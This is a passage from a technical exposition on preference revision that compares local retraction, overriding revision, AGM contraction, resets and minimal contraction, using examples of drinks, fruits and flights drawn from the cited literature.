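If no path leads from a to c, the observer can add c ≻ a without removing anything. This may still add many other comparisons, because everything at or above c now ranks above everything at or below a. For example, if the person chooses juice over water, the assistant adds one arrow but gains three comparisons, since tea and coffee now rank above water too.

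The search has to include options that nobody is currently offering. An example comes from Chomicki and Song, in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, which concerns people who revise their preferences while searching a database. A user prefers newer cars within each make, and also prefers a 1999 Volkswagen to a 1999 Kia. It follows that a 2002 Volkswagen ranks above a 1997 Kia:

2002 Volkswagen ≻ 1999 Volkswagen ≻ 1999 Kia ≻ 1997 Kia

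The database contains neither of the 1999 cars, so a search limited to the cars in it would miss this path and wrongly accept a preference for the 1997 Kia over the 2002 Volkswagen.

Adding several preferences at once can also introduce a contradiction. Suppose another customer ranks tea above coffee and lemonade above water, and the assistant then learns that they also rank coffee above lemonade and water above tea. Each new preference is consistent with the old graph, but together they complete the cycle tea → coffee → lemonade → water → tea. Chomicki describes a case with this structure in *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* and points out that once the first preference is in the model, the second conflicts with the result. The assistant should therefore add new preferences one at a time and test each against the updated graph, which reveals the contradiction but doesn't remove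 it.

### Why a deleted comparison comes back

When the test finds a conflict, the obvious repair is to delete the comparison that the new preference reverses. The assistant would delete tea ≻ juice and enter juice ≻ tea. This is local retraction, and Cadilhac and colleagues show why it fails with three options:

| Line | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≻ x2 | already in the model |
| 2 | x2 ≻ x3 | already in the model |
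| 3 | x1 ≻ x3 | lines 1 and 2, by transitivity |
| 4 | x3 ≻ x1 | new evidence, so the observer deletes line 3 |
| 5 | x1 ≻ x3 | lines 1 and 2 again, by transitivity |
| 6 | x1 ≻ x1 | lines 5 and 4, by transitivity |

Line 6 violates irreflexivity. With tea, coffee and juice as the three options, the model once more implies that tea ranks above itself.

In the assistant's graph, the deletion does nothing, because the graph never had an arrow from tea to juice. A program that stores the whole closure as a list has an entry to delete, but the entry returns the next time the program computes the closure. Skipping that computation wouldn't help, since the list would still contain tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ juice and juice ≻ tea, which form a cycle.

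In general, the closure contains a ≻ c whenever any path leads from a to c, so a derived comparison returns unless the observer removes at least one arrow from every path that supports it.

Deleting a comparison also fails when it has evidence of its own. If the assistant had also seen the person choose tea over juice three times, the graph would have a direct arrow from tea to juice. Deleting that arrow would discard three observations and still leave the path through coffee. Local retraction works only when the direct arrow is the only path between the two options. For instance, if the new evidence had been coffee ≻ tea, the assistant could have reversed the arrow from tea to coffee.

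### A second path

Suppose the assistant has also seen the person choose tea over milk once and milk over juice four times. Two separate paths now support tea ≻ juice:

| Path | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Through coffee | tea ≻ coffee (seen 5 times) | coffee ≻ juice (seen twice) |
| Through milk | tea ≻ milk (seen once) | milk ≻ juice (seen 4 times) |

The assistant searches from tea, finds the path through coffee and stops. Deleting tea ≻ juice would be useless, so it deletes coffee ≻ juice, the comparison on that path with less evidence, and then adds juice ≻ tea. The graph now contains the cycle tea → milk → juice → tea, so the model is still inconsistent even though the assistant has discarded two observations.

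To avoid this, it has to repeat the search after each deletion and add juice ≻ tea only when no path from tea to juice remains. In this graph it must delete two comparisons, one from each path. It can do so in four ways, and the path test gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Local corrections in conversation

In their 2011 rules for dialogue, Cadilhac and colleagues treat each day or time as a variable with two values, such as meeting on the 27th or not. In one of their examples, a speaker offers the 27th and then remembers a seminar. The rule for corrections replaces each entry that favours the 27th with its opposite, keeps any of the original's conditions, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

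A second rule covers plans that fall through. For example, two people agree to meet next week, then find that their diaries don't match, and one of them says the week won't work. The rule removes that week from the conditions attached to the preferences that follow, but it doesn't record a preference against the week, since both people wanted it. When it is unclear what a speaker is rejecting, the method waits for more information. Someone who answers "no" to a meeting on the morning of the 25th, for instance, may object to the date or only to the morning.

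The 2011 method also tests whether the preferences are consistent. They must be transitive and irreflexive, and they must fit calendar facts, such as that no Wednesday is a Tuesday. If an explanation or a clarifying question leads to a contradiction, the method treats the contradiction as a sign that the speaker has implicitly corrected an earlier preference, and it applies the correction rule. The method can therefore detect a cycle, but the correction rule may not remove it.

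The researchers consider this harmless in dialogue, where speakers avoid contradicting themselves, and the form of the preferences probably helps too. When a variable has only two values, each row of its table contains a single comparison, so no chain within the row can bring a deleted comparison back. If the dependency graph has no cycle either, some ranking satisfies the net whatever its rows contain, and reversing a row is always safe. (This doesn't cover every dialogue, because the rule for "Thursday or Friday" makes the preferences about the two days depend on each other.)

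Deleting one comparison can fail when there are three or more values, as when someone ranks Monday above Tuesday and Tuesday above Wednesday. The 2011 method can merge separate days into one variable with many values, but the researchers did not model rankings of several days, although most of their annotators inferred such a ranking from one of the dialogues. The correction rule therefore had little chance to fail in their evaluation. Chains of three are very common, however, when observing someone's drink orders.

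### Overriding preferences in a database

Chomicki and Song study *overriding revision*, a method that amounts to local retraction, and prove when it works. One option ranks above another if the new preferences rank it higher, or if they don't rank the two options and the old preferences rank it higher. They then take the transitive closure of the result. The method drops only the old comparisons that the new preferences directly reverse.

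Deleting one comparison fails when the old and new preferences have a hidden conflict. In Chomicki's later definition, a hidden conflict occurs when the new preferences rank c above a, the old ones contain a path from a to c through at least one other option, and the new preferences reverse none of the steps on that path. The assistant's model contains tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ juice, so juice ≻ tea creates a hidden conflict because it reverses neither of them.

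One of Chomicki and Song's theorems covers new preferences that form a single chain. If the old and new preferences are each transitive and irreflexive, and there is no hidden conflict, then the revised preferences are also transitive and irreflexive. Chomicki adds that the absence of hidden conflicts is also necessary. A single new comparison is a chain of two options, so local retraction succeeds exactly when no option lies between those two in the old ranking. For example, the assistant can't swap tea and juice this way if coffee lies between them.

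Even when a swap succeeds, its result depends on what the observer stores. Chomicki and Song treat every pair in the old relation as a separate preference. If the person turned out to prefer coffee to tea, their method would keep tea ≻ juice and rank the drinks coffee ≻ tea ≻ juice. In the assistant's original graph without milk, tea ≻ juice depended on the arrow from tea to coffee, so reversing that arrow leaves tea and juice unranked. The graph gives the more cautious answer, which seems right for an observer who has never seen the person choose between tea and juice.

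Another theorem needs no condition about hidden conflicts, but it requires the new preferences to sort all the options into tiers. Each option ranks above everything in lower tiers, and options in the same tier are not ranked against each other. Suppose all four drinks were available when the person took juice, and the assistant infers that juice ranks above tea, coffee and milk. The new preferences then have two tiers, with juice alone at the top. They reverse tea ≻ juice, coffee ≻ juice and milk ≻ juice, which breaks both paths and makes the revised model consistent. If the café had run out of milk, the assistant could not have inferred from the choice how milk ranks against juice, and the path through milk would have remained.

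If the only new evidence is juice ≻ tea, no overriding revision gives a consistent model, because it must keep every old comparison that the new one doesn't directly reverse. The observer must therefore give up something that the new evidence doesn't cover.

A compromise between old and new preferences doesn't avoid this problem. Chomicki also considers Pareto composition, which drops both preferences when an old one and a new one directly conflict. In the drinks example, it drops tea ≻ juice and juice ≻ tea but keeps the comparisons with coffee, so the transitive closure restores tea ≻ juice. The result is consistent, but it is the old model again, and the new evidence is lost.

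### Cycles created by assumptions

The path test covers only the comparisons in the graph. Many models also assume that preferences stay the same under certain changes, and such an assumption can create a cycle that isn't in the recorded choices.

Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, give an example with a bottle of wine and a pair of socks that can arrive on different days. The observer sees three choices:

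- wine today over socks today
- socks in one day over wine in two days
- socks in two days over wine in one day

These involve six different options, so they can't form a cycle. But economists often assume *stationarity*, which means that delaying two rewards by the same amount doesn't change how a person ranks them. Someone who prefers wine to socks today must then also prefer wine to socks when both arrive tomorrow, or when both arrive the day after. Adding these implied preferences gives

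wine in 1 day ≻ socks in 1 day ≻ wine in 2 days ≻ socks in 2 days ≻ wine in 1 day

which is a cycle. The discounting example from the previous section leads to the same kind of trouble with only two choices. Stationarity turns the person's choice of $100 today over $110 tomorrow into a preference for $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, which is the reverse of what they plan.

To find such conflicts, the observer can add every comparison that the assumption implies and then search the larger graph. Caradonna and Chambers prove that this finds every such conflict as long as the changes commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Delays commute, since waiting two days and then three is the same as waiting three and then two.

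When the changes don't commute, a conflict can escape even the larger search. Caradonna and Chambers consider endless sequences of prizes, and assume that putting the same prize at the front of two sequences doesn't change their ranking. (Putting a in front and then b gives a different sequence from b and then a, so these changes don't commute.) Let x and y be two sequences, and suppose the person has these preferences:

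- a then x ≻ b then y
- b then x ≻ a then y
- c then y ≻ d then x
- d then y ≻ c then x

There is no cycle here, and adding all the implied comparisons doesn't produce one. Yet the person can't have a complete ranking that fits the assumption. If y is at least as good as x, then "b then y" is at least as good as "b then x", and likewise with a in front. The first two preferences then form a cycle:

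a then x ≻ b then y ≽ b then x ≻ a then y ≽ a then x

If instead x ≽ y (x is at least as good as y), the last two preferences form a cycle in the same way. A model that leaves x and y unranked avoids the contradiction, but any later observation that ranked them would create one.

In all these cases, the error may lie in the assumption as easily as in the choices. If a person's choices violate stationarity, an observer may do better to drop that assumption than to delete any of the recorded comparisons.

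### Conditional preferences

One row of a CP-net can also stand for many arrows between outcomes, because it is read "all else being equal." If the dependency graph has no cycle, the whole network is consistent as long as each row is, so the observer only has to run the path test on the values within the row it is changing.

Cyclic dependencies make the check harder. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give a net with two variables that depend on each other. Its structure fits someone who wants socks that match their shirt but a shirt that contrasts with their socks:

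| Condition | Preference |
|---|---|
| black shirt | black socks ≻ white socks |
| white shirt | white socks ≻ black socks |
| black socks | white shirt ≻ black shirt |
| white socks | black shirt ≻ white shirt |

Each row is fine by itself. But a person who starts in a black shirt and black socks can change to a white shirt, then to white socks, then back to a black shirt, and then back to black socks. Each change is an improvement, and the fourth restores the original outfit, so the net is inconsistent.

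An observer can't avoid the problem by banning cyclic dependencies, because some ordinary preferences need them. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine if the main course is meat and white if it is fish. Each variable depends on the other, yet the preferences are consistent because both matching dinners rank above both mismatched ones. No net without cyclic dependencies expresses the same preferences.

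Goldsmith and colleagues prove that testing consistency is PSPACE-complete for nets in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as any in NP, so a fast general method is very unlikely. The proof translates planning problems into nets. Each action becomes a preference rule, each step of a plan becomes an improvement, and a plan that leads back to its starting point becomes a cycle.

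When the path test compares two whole outcomes, it must decide whether the net entails that one ranks above the other. This problem is also PSPACE-complete in general, even if the observer knows that the net is consistent.

Conditions can also overlap if the observer writes them as separate rules instead of listing every combination of parent values. "Juice on hot days" and "tea in the afternoon" contradict each other on a hot afternoon. If each condition is a plain list of requirements, the observer can find such clashes by comparing the rules in pairs. But Goldsmith and colleagues show that when conditions can be arbitrary logical formulas, checking that the rules cover every case without clashing is coNP-complete, which again makes a fast general method unlikely.

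The low polynomial time that Cadilhac and colleagues give for their test therefore applies when the observer can list the options and compute the closure over the list. This is practical for the values in one row of a table, or for the outcomes of ten yes-or-no features, but thirty such features have more than a billion outcomes. An observer modeling that many features can keep the computation manageable by avoiding cyclic dependencies and recording new evidence in single rows. But a choice between outcomes that differ in several features, such as soup with turmeric and plain fish, doesn't fit in any one row.

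## Removing enough earlier preferences, then adding the new one

Local retraction fails because it removes too little. An observer can avoid this by first removing enough of the old model for the new preference to fit, and then adding the preference.

This procedure comes from AGM, the theory of belief revision, which has three operations. Expansion adds a belief without checking whether it fits. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a belief and keeps the whole consistent. The Levi identity, which bears the name of the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

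K ∗ p = (K − ¬p) + p

Here K is a body of beliefs, and the symbols ∗, − and + stand for revision, contraction and expansion. To come to believe p, you first stop believing that p is false, then add p.

In a model of strict preferences, the only comparison between tea and juice that rules out juice ≻ tea is tea ≻ juice. The assistant therefore contracts by tea ≻ juice, which leaves the model without a ranking of the two drinks, and then adds juice ≻ tea. This addition cannot create a cycle because no path from tea to juice is left.

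The Levi identity doesn't specify which supporting comparisons to remove. In the graph tea → coffee → juice, removing either arrow breaks the path from tea to juice. Methods of preference revision differ mainly in how they make or avoid this choice.

### Looking for the closest ranking

Sven Ove Hansson applied the AGM approach to preferences in 1995. He covered four kinds of change: gaining a preference, losing one, adding an option to those under consideration, and dropping an option.

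*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) describes Hansson's model, which represents a person's preferences by a set of relations, each of which is one way the preferences could be. A statement holds in the model only if it holds in every relation in the set. To revise the model, Hansson looks for relations that contain the new preference and are otherwise as similar as possible to the old ones. If there are finitely many options, he can measure the difference between two relations by counting the comparisons that appear in one but not the other.

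Grüne-Yanoff's example is a diner who prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus again, the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan. Three complete rankings include the new preference:

| Ranking | Old comparisons lost | New comparisons gained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ≻ Afghan ≻ Bangladeshi | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi ≻ Chinese ≻ Afghan | 2 | 2 | 4 |
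| Chinese ≻ Bangladeshi ≻ Afghan | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If every relation has to be a complete ranking, Hansson's rule keeps the first two and rejects the third. The revised model doesn't settle where Bangladeshi food belongs, but it rules out the middle position. If incomplete relations are allowed, the relation that contains only Chinese ≻ Afghan ties with the first two, because it loses three comparisons and gains one. The model then no longer rules out anything about Bangladeshi food. Requiring completeness therefore affects how much of the old model survives.

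Hansson also uses the Levi identity in reverse, defining revision first and then describing contraction in terms of it (Alechina, Liu and Logan, *Efficient Minimal Preference Change*, 2018). Contracting by a preference means changing the model so that it allows the preference to be false.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons why a person should change as few preferences as possible. Revision takes effort, especially when it means giving up something like an appetite or an addiction. Old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and keep a sense of who they are.

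These reasons apply to people revising their own preferences. An assistant editing a graph has no appetites to overcome, but the point about forgotten reasoning applies to it in a similar way, because its recorded comparisons preserve the results of past observations that it may not be able to repeat.

### Revision by resets

Cadilhac and colleagues use the same two steps as AGM. They call the first step downdating, and describe it as cutting the model back to a largest part that is consistent with the new preference. Their formal definition relies on *resets*. A reset is a copy of the model in which some of the comparisons have changed direction. To revise a model N by a new preference φ, the observer does the following:

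1. It checks whether the transitive closure of N contradicts φ. If not, it adds φ and stops.
2. If there is a contradiction, it considers the resets of N that are consistent with φ.
3. It prefers the resets that change the fewest comparisons. Among those that change equally many, it prefers to change comparisons with a high *preference surrender value*, a number that depends on the structure of the CP-net.
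4. It keeps only the comparisons that all the preferred resets have in common.
5. It adds φ.

In symbols, where > is the ranking of resets in step 3:

N ∗ φ = ⋂{Resetᵢ(N) : Resetᵢ(N) is >-maximal and Resetᵢ(N) + φ is consistent} + φ

The symbol ⋂ stands for the intersection in step 4. If φ contradicts itself, as tea ≻ tea does, the result is a contradiction.

Cadilhac and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that contains a ≻ b and b ≻ c, which the observer revises by c ≻ a. Changing one comparison is enough, and there are two ways to do it:

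| | First comparison | Second comparison | Ranking after adding c ≻ a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | a ≻ b | b ≻ c | inconsistent |
| Reset 1 | a ≻ b | c ≻ b | c ≻ a ≻ b |
| Reset 2 | b ≻ a | b ≻ c | b ≻ c ≻ a |

Each reset makes one change, and both comparisons have the same surrender value because a, b and c are values of a single variable. The resets therefore tie. Their intersection is empty, so the revised model contains only c ≻ a.

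The formal definition doesn't quite match the description of downdating, because a reset that contains c ≻ b isn't part of the old model, which contained b ≻ c. This doesn't change the rankings in the table, since c ≻ b already follows from c ≻ a and a ≻ b. It could matter later, though, if one reset ranks above all the others. The reversed comparison then enters the model as a direct one, although no observation supports it. If the observer later found that c ≻ a was a mistake and withdrew it, the reversed comparison would remain. An observer that deletes comparisons instead of reversing them avoids this problem.

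### Is it right to give up both comparisons?

The drinks example has the same structure, with tea as a, coffee as b and juice as c. After revision, the assistant's model contains only juice ≻ tea. The revision removes all seven earlier observations, despite the requirement to retract as little as possible.

The loss grows with the length of the path. If the person takes the last drink over the first in a chain of ten, there are nine equally good resets, each of which reverses a different comparison. No earlier comparison holds in all nine, so the closure shrinks from 45 comparisons to one, the new one.

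Deleting one comparison would have been enough to make the model consistent, but the model would then imply the reverse of that comparison. Suppose the assistant deletes coffee ≻ juice, keeps tea ≻ coffee and adds juice ≻ tea. The graph is now juice → tea → coffee, so the assistant will predict juice ≻ coffee, although it has twice seen the person choose the opposite. If it deletes tea ≻ coffee instead, the model implies coffee ≻ tea, contrary to five observations. The assistant can leave the position of coffee open only by deleting both comparisons.

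This is a good argument for caution when the two comparisons are equally doubtful. If exactly one of them is wrong and the assistant picks at random, its new predictions about coffee are as likely to be wrong as right.

Still, the cautious result loses information that the evidence supports. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2022) discuss a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then says they prefer the comedy to the arthouse film. Haret and Wallner measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs that they order differently. The rankings comedy ≻ arthouse ≻ biopic and biopic ≻ comedy ≻ arthouse are both at distance two from the old one. The ranking comedy ≻ biopic ≻ arthouse is at distance three, and they argue that the service should exclude it because it keeps none of the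 old preferences. But a model that contains only comedy ≻ arthouse allows all three rankings.

Listing more comparisons doesn't help. Haret and Wallner prove that no single set of comparisons allows exactly the two closest rankings. A set can include the arthouse film above the biopic, or the biopic above the comedy, but it can't express that at least one of these holds. They also prove that a method that selects the closest rankings will sometimes produce a result that no single set of comparisons can express, for any distance measure that meets four mild conditions: it is the same in both directions, doesn't change when the options are renamed, increases with the number of pairs in opposite order, and ignores any beginning or ending that the two rankings share. Cadilhac and colleagues could not have kept the information that at least one of the two preferences holds without changing the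 format of their model.

The assistant could instead keep two candidate rankings of the drinks:

- juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee
- coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea

This would help the assistant learn more from the next choice between tea and coffee, though it wouldn't help predict that choice, because the candidates disagree about the pair. If the person takes coffee over tea, only the second candidate fits, so the assistant also learns coffee ≻ juice. With only juice ≻ tea in the model, the same choice would leave coffee and juice unranked. The drawback is that the model starts as one set of comparisons and ends as a list of alternatives, which Haret and Wallner note makes it harder to revise again.

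The cautious result also causes a problem if the assistant fills gaps with indifference to make predictions, as Cadilhac and colleagues do. In the revised drinks model, both comparisons with coffee are missing, so the assistant would fill in tea ∼ coffee and coffee ∼ juice. These imply tea ∼ juice, which contradicts the juice ≻ tea that it has just added. To avoid this, the assistant would have to leave the gaps open, so it couldn't yet predict choices that involve coffee.

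Belief revision has names for these approaches. *Maxichoice* contraction keeps one of the largest parts of the model that don't imply the unwanted belief. *Full meet* contraction keeps only what all of those parts share, and *partial meet* contraction keeps what a preferred selection of them share. The 2015 method has the structure of partial meet contraction, so how much it loses depends on how selective its ranking of resets is. Within a single variable, the ranking considers only the number of changes and ignores how many observations support each comparison. Giving up both comparisons is reasonable when nothing distinguishes them, but the method also treats them as tied when the assistant has grounds to prefer one.

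The loss of earlier preferences is at least local. In another example from Cadilhac and colleagues, a variable has one ranking for each of two conditions, and revising the ranking under one condition leaves the other intact. If the assistant kept separate rankings for hot and cool days, learning that the person prefers juice to tea on hot days would not affect the ranking for cool days. Comparisons that are not on any path from tea to juice also remain, because no preferred reset needs to change them.

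There can be too many possible resets to compare, however. If ten other drinks each lie on their own two-step path from tea to juice, the observer has to change one comparison on every path. Either of the two comparisons on a path will do, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small resets. Cadilhac and colleagues acknowledge that the number of candidate revisions can grow exponentially in the worst case.

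### Removing the fewest comparisons

Alechina and colleagues avoid comparing candidates by settling for one of the smallest possible contractions. They presented this approach first in *Minimal preference change* (2013). In their main example, Alice ranks four fruits:

apple ≻ pear ≻ orange ≻ banana

She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas to apples. To revise her preferences by banana ≻ apple, she first has to contract by apple ≻ banana.

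The method works on a closed set of preferences, which already includes everything that follows by transitivity. Alice's closed set S has six comparisons, one for each pair of fruits. A minimal contraction of S by a preference p is a set S − p that meets three conditions:

- S − p is a subset of S.
- p does not follow from S − p.
- No other subset of S from which p does not follow has more members.

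Alechina and colleagues prove that the size of the loss is easy to calculate. To contract by a ≻ b, an observer has to remove one comparison for each option between a and b, plus a ≻ b itself:

cost(a ≻ b) = 1 + |{x : a ≻ x and x ≻ b}|

Pear and orange lie between apple and banana, so Alice has to remove three comparisons. She can't manage with fewer, because each fruit in between provides a separate way to derive apple ≻ banana:

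- apple ≻ pear and pear ≻ banana
- apple ≻ orange and orange ≻ banana

These two derivations have no comparison in common. Alice must remove at least one comparison from each, as well as apple ≻ banana.

Removing three comparisons is enough. Suppose she removes apple ≻ banana, pear ≻ banana and orange ≻ banana, where pear and orange are the fruits ranked between apple and banana. Pear ≻ banana could come back only if it followed from pear ≻ x and x ≻ banana for some fruit x. That x would rank below pear, and therefore below apple, so it would also lie between apple and banana. But she has already removed x ≻ banana for every such x. The same reasoning works for any number of options.

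### Three orders from the same evidence

Alice can break each of the two derivations in two ways, which gives four combinations. Three of them are minimal contractions:

| Removed along with apple ≻ banana | Kept | Order after adding banana ≻ apple |
|---|---|---|
| pear ≻ banana, orange ≻ banana | apple ≻ pear, apple ≻ orange, pear ≻ orange | banana, apple, pear, orange |
| apple ≻ pear, apple ≻ orange | pear ≻ orange, pear ≻ banana, orange ≻ banana | pear, orange, banana, apple |
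| apple ≻ pear, orange ≻ banana | apple ≻ orange, pear ≻ orange, pear ≻ banana | pear, banana, apple, orange |

In the first order, banana has moved up to just above apple. In the second, apple has moved down to just below banana. In the third, both have moved and are now next to each other, between pear and orange.

The remaining combination is to remove apple ≻ orange and pear ≻ banana. This breaks both two-step derivations but leaves the longer path apple → pear → orange → banana, so apple ≻ banana still follows. Alice would have to remove pear ≻ orange as well, making four removals in total. Because breaking every two-step derivation is not always enough, an observer also has to check that the remaining comparisons are closed under transitivity.

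Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, analyze a chain of four options with the same structure and count all four contractions as minimal. Under their weaker definition, a contraction is minimal if the observer can't put back any part of what it removed. The four-comparison contraction meets this definition. If Alice restored apple ≻ orange, for example, apple ≻ banana would follow again through orange. Alechina and colleagues reject this contraction because a smaller one exists.

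### A fast algorithm with a fixed choice

The algorithm that Alechina and colleagues propose always removes the same kind of comparison. To contract by a ≻ b, it takes these steps:

1. List the options that rank below a.
2. List the options that rank above b.
3. For each option x on both lists, delete x ≻ b.
4. Delete a ≻ b.

With apple as a and banana as b, the options on both lists are pear and orange. The algorithm deletes pear ≻ banana, orange ≻ banana and apple ≻ banana, which is the contraction in the first row of the table. Adding banana ≻ apple then always gives the order banana, apple, pear, orange.

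The contraction's running time grows in proportion to the number of options. If the observer keeps both lists in a fixed order, it can find the options they share by going through each list once. With 1,000 options, the contraction takes a few thousand steps. This assumes the observer already has the closed set, which can contain 499,500 comparisons for a chain of that length. Adding the new preference can take longer than the contraction if the ranking is incomplete, because every option above banana must then rank above every option below apple.

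The algorithm is fast because it doesn't compare other possible revisions. It assumes that the model underrated the newly preferred option and ranked everything else correctly. This assumption suits Alice, who has learned something good about bananas. If she had learned instead that apples upset her stomach, the algorithm would still put banana at the top, although it would make more sense to move apple to the bottom and leave the other fruits alone.

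Mindolin and Chomicki's *prefix* contraction instead removes the comparisons that start a path from apple to banana: apple ≻ pear, apple ≻ orange and apple ≻ banana. Adding banana ≻ apple then gives pear, orange, banana, apple. Both methods remove the same number of comparisons, but Alice's favourite fruit is now pear under prefix contraction and banana under the other method.

Mindolin and Chomicki don't expect the first result to be right. They imagine a person who searches a database, discards a preference, and sees how the results change. If the results seem wrong, the person can undo the change, discard more preferences, or name some that the program must keep. An arbitrary first choice does less harm here than in a program that revises its model without anyone's knowledge.

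Their experiments show that even a minimal contraction can remove many additional preferences. They built preferences among hockey players from National Hockey League statistics, with 2,000 to 5,000 comparisons in each test. In one set of tests, when they discarded at most 35 comparisons at a time, the prefix method had to remove another 16 to 23 for each one. When they discarded a large number of similar comparisons, the figure fell to between 0.1 and 1.1, because the same additional removals worked for several discarded comparisons. With few comparisons to discard and none to protect, the programs finished in less than a tenth of a second.

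### The trouble with indifference

Alechina and colleagues also allow statements of indifference, but they leave out one rule that many models include. In their system, if someone is indifferent between ice cream and sorbet and prefers fruit salad to ice cream, it doesn't follow that they prefer fruit salad to sorbet. The person might find ice cream and sorbet equally tasty, prefer fruit salad to ice cream for health reasons, and not know how healthy sorbet is. The researchers also leave the rule out because they know of no efficient way to find a minimal contraction when it is included.

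Leaving out the rule creates a gap in their version of the Levi identity. To revise by a new preference, they first contract by any statement in the closed set that concerns the same two options and conflicts with it. They assume the set contains such a statement whenever adding the new preference makes the set inconsistent. This holds if the set contains only strict preferences, but it can fail with indifference. Suppose a person ranks tea above coffee and is indifferent between tea and juice, and the assistant then learns coffee ≻ juice. Tea ≻ juice now follows, which contradicts tea ∼ juice. But the old set contains nothing about coffee and juice, so there is nothing to contract by, and the contradiction remains. With the missing rule, the old set would have contained juice ≻ coffee, and the assistant could have contracted by that.

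### What the observer stores

The number of comparisons that must be removed depends on what counts as a comparison. Alechina and colleagues count every comparison in the closed set, while a graph like the assistant's stores only direct comparisons.

Suppose an observer has seen Alice choose only between neighbouring fruits. Its graph is apple → pear → orange → banana, with three direct comparisons and one path from apple to banana. Deleting any one of the three breaks the path, but the effects on the closure differ:

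| Deleted | Lost from the closure | Order after adding banana ≻ apple |
|---|---|---|
| apple ≻ pear | 3 comparisons | pear, orange, banana, apple |
| pear ≻ orange | 4 comparisons | orange, banana, apple, pear |
| orange ≻ banana | 3 comparisons | banana, apple, pear, orange |

Deleting pear ≻ orange cuts the chain in the middle, so apple and pear are no longer ranked above orange and banana. This removes one direct comparison, as each of the other two deletions does, but it removes more rankings from the closure, so it isn't a minimal contraction in the sense of Alechina and colleagues.

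Cutting a chain of n options after the first i of them removes i × (n − i) comparisons from the closure. For ten drinks, a cut at either end removes 9 and a cut in the middle removes 25. A rule that minimises losses from the closure therefore favours cuts near the ends of a chain, however strong the evidence for the comparisons there.

The order pear, banana, apple, orange doesn't appear in this table, although it was one of the three minimal results for the closed set. Reaching it would require giving up apple ≻ pear and orange ≻ banana but keeping apple ≻ orange. In the graph, apple ≻ orange is a conclusion that follows only from the path through pear, so removing the premise apple ≻ pear removes it too.

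In Alechina and colleagues' original example, Alice states five preferences directly, and only apple ≻ banana follows from the others. Deleting pear ≻ orange would not help her, because she would still prefer apples to oranges and oranges to bananas. She has to give up two of her five statements, and all three minimal orders are available to her. Her position differs from that of this observer's Alice, but both have the same closed set, so a method that uses only the closed set has to treat them alike.

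When an observer learns from choices, counting every preference in the closure counts the same evidence more than once. Apple ≻ pear, apple ≻ orange and apple ≻ banana may all depend on one occasion when Alice took an apple instead of a pear, but removing them would count as three losses. Alechina and colleagues mention a related objection to counting, that logically equivalent statements should perhaps count only once. The size of the closure is still useful for showing how many predictions a deletion affects. But to give up as little evidence as possible, an observer should count direct comparisons and record which ones they are.

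The 2015 method's result also depends on what the observer stores. If the observer stores only the three neighbouring comparisons, there are three equally good resets with nothing in common, so only banana ≻ apple survives. If the observer stores Alice's five statements, the smallest resets change two of them and correspond to the three minimal orders, all of which rank pear above orange. The revised model then contains both pear ≻ orange and banana ≻ apple. Full meet contraction would lose pear ≻ orange even from the closed set, because it also includes the four-comparison contraction, which removes pear ≻ orange.

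## Choosing which earlier preferences to give up

The assistant can accept juice ≻ tea by giving up either tea ≻ coffee or coffee ≻ juice. Either choice restores consistency and removes only one comparison, so the assistant needs some other reason to give up one rather than the other.

In belief revision, one belief is more *entrenched* than another if a person would be more reluctant to give it up. For example, Cadilhac and colleagues say that a law of nature is more entrenched than a contingent fact because it is more useful in reasoning. They warn that defining entrenchment for beliefs involves causation and explanation, which are notoriously hard to analyse. Entrenchment may be easier to define for preferences, because an observer can look at how they depend on one another, how much evidence supports them, or which ones the person insists on keeping.

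### Giving up dependent preferences first

Cadilhac and colleagues base entrenchment on the dependency graph of the CP-net. Each variable has a preference surrender value, and the higher it is, the sooner the observer gives up preferences over that variable:

- A variable with no parents has the value 0.
- Any other variable has a value one higher than the highest value among its parents.
- Variables that depend on each other in a cycle share a value, which the observer calculates from their parents outside the cycle.

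A preference counts as more basic if fewer other factors influence it. In the paper's two-variable example, X₁ can be a or not-a, and X₂ can be b, c or d.

| Variable | Condition | Preferences | Surrender value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | none | one value above the other | 0 |
| X₂ | a | d ≻ c and c ≻ b | 1 |
| X₂ | not-a | d ≻ b and b ≻ c | 1 |

The observer then learns that c ≻ d when a holds. It reverses d ≻ c in that row and leaves X₁ and the other row alone. The surrender values don't affect this result, because the whole conflict lies within one row and no change to X₁ would remove it. If the observer had instead learned that c ≻ d in the other row, it would have had to choose between d ≻ b and b ≻ c. Their surrender values tie at 1, so it would have given up both, as it did with the drinks.

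The surrender value can't distinguish between preferences over the same variable, but it can help when a conflict involves several. Suppose the traveller from the flight example picks a nonstop night flight over a day flight with a stop. Her CP-net implies the opposite, because in it she prefers a stop by day and prefers day to night. Under the original semantics of CP-nets, reversing either preference is enough to resolve the conflict. Time has a surrender value of 0 and Stops has a surrender value of 1, so the observer reverses the preference about stops. It now expects her to prefer nonstop flights by day and still to prefer day to night.

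However, the method compares the number of changes before it compares surrender values. Suppose another traveller also prefers day flights, and ranks seats window ≻ aisle ≻ middle by day and aisle ≻ middle ≻ window at night. She then picks a middle seat at night over an aisle seat by day. The observer can account for this choice with one change, by reversing day ≻ night, or with two, by reversing aisle ≻ middle in both the day and night rankings. It therefore gives up her preference for day flights, although that preference has the lowest surrender value in the net.

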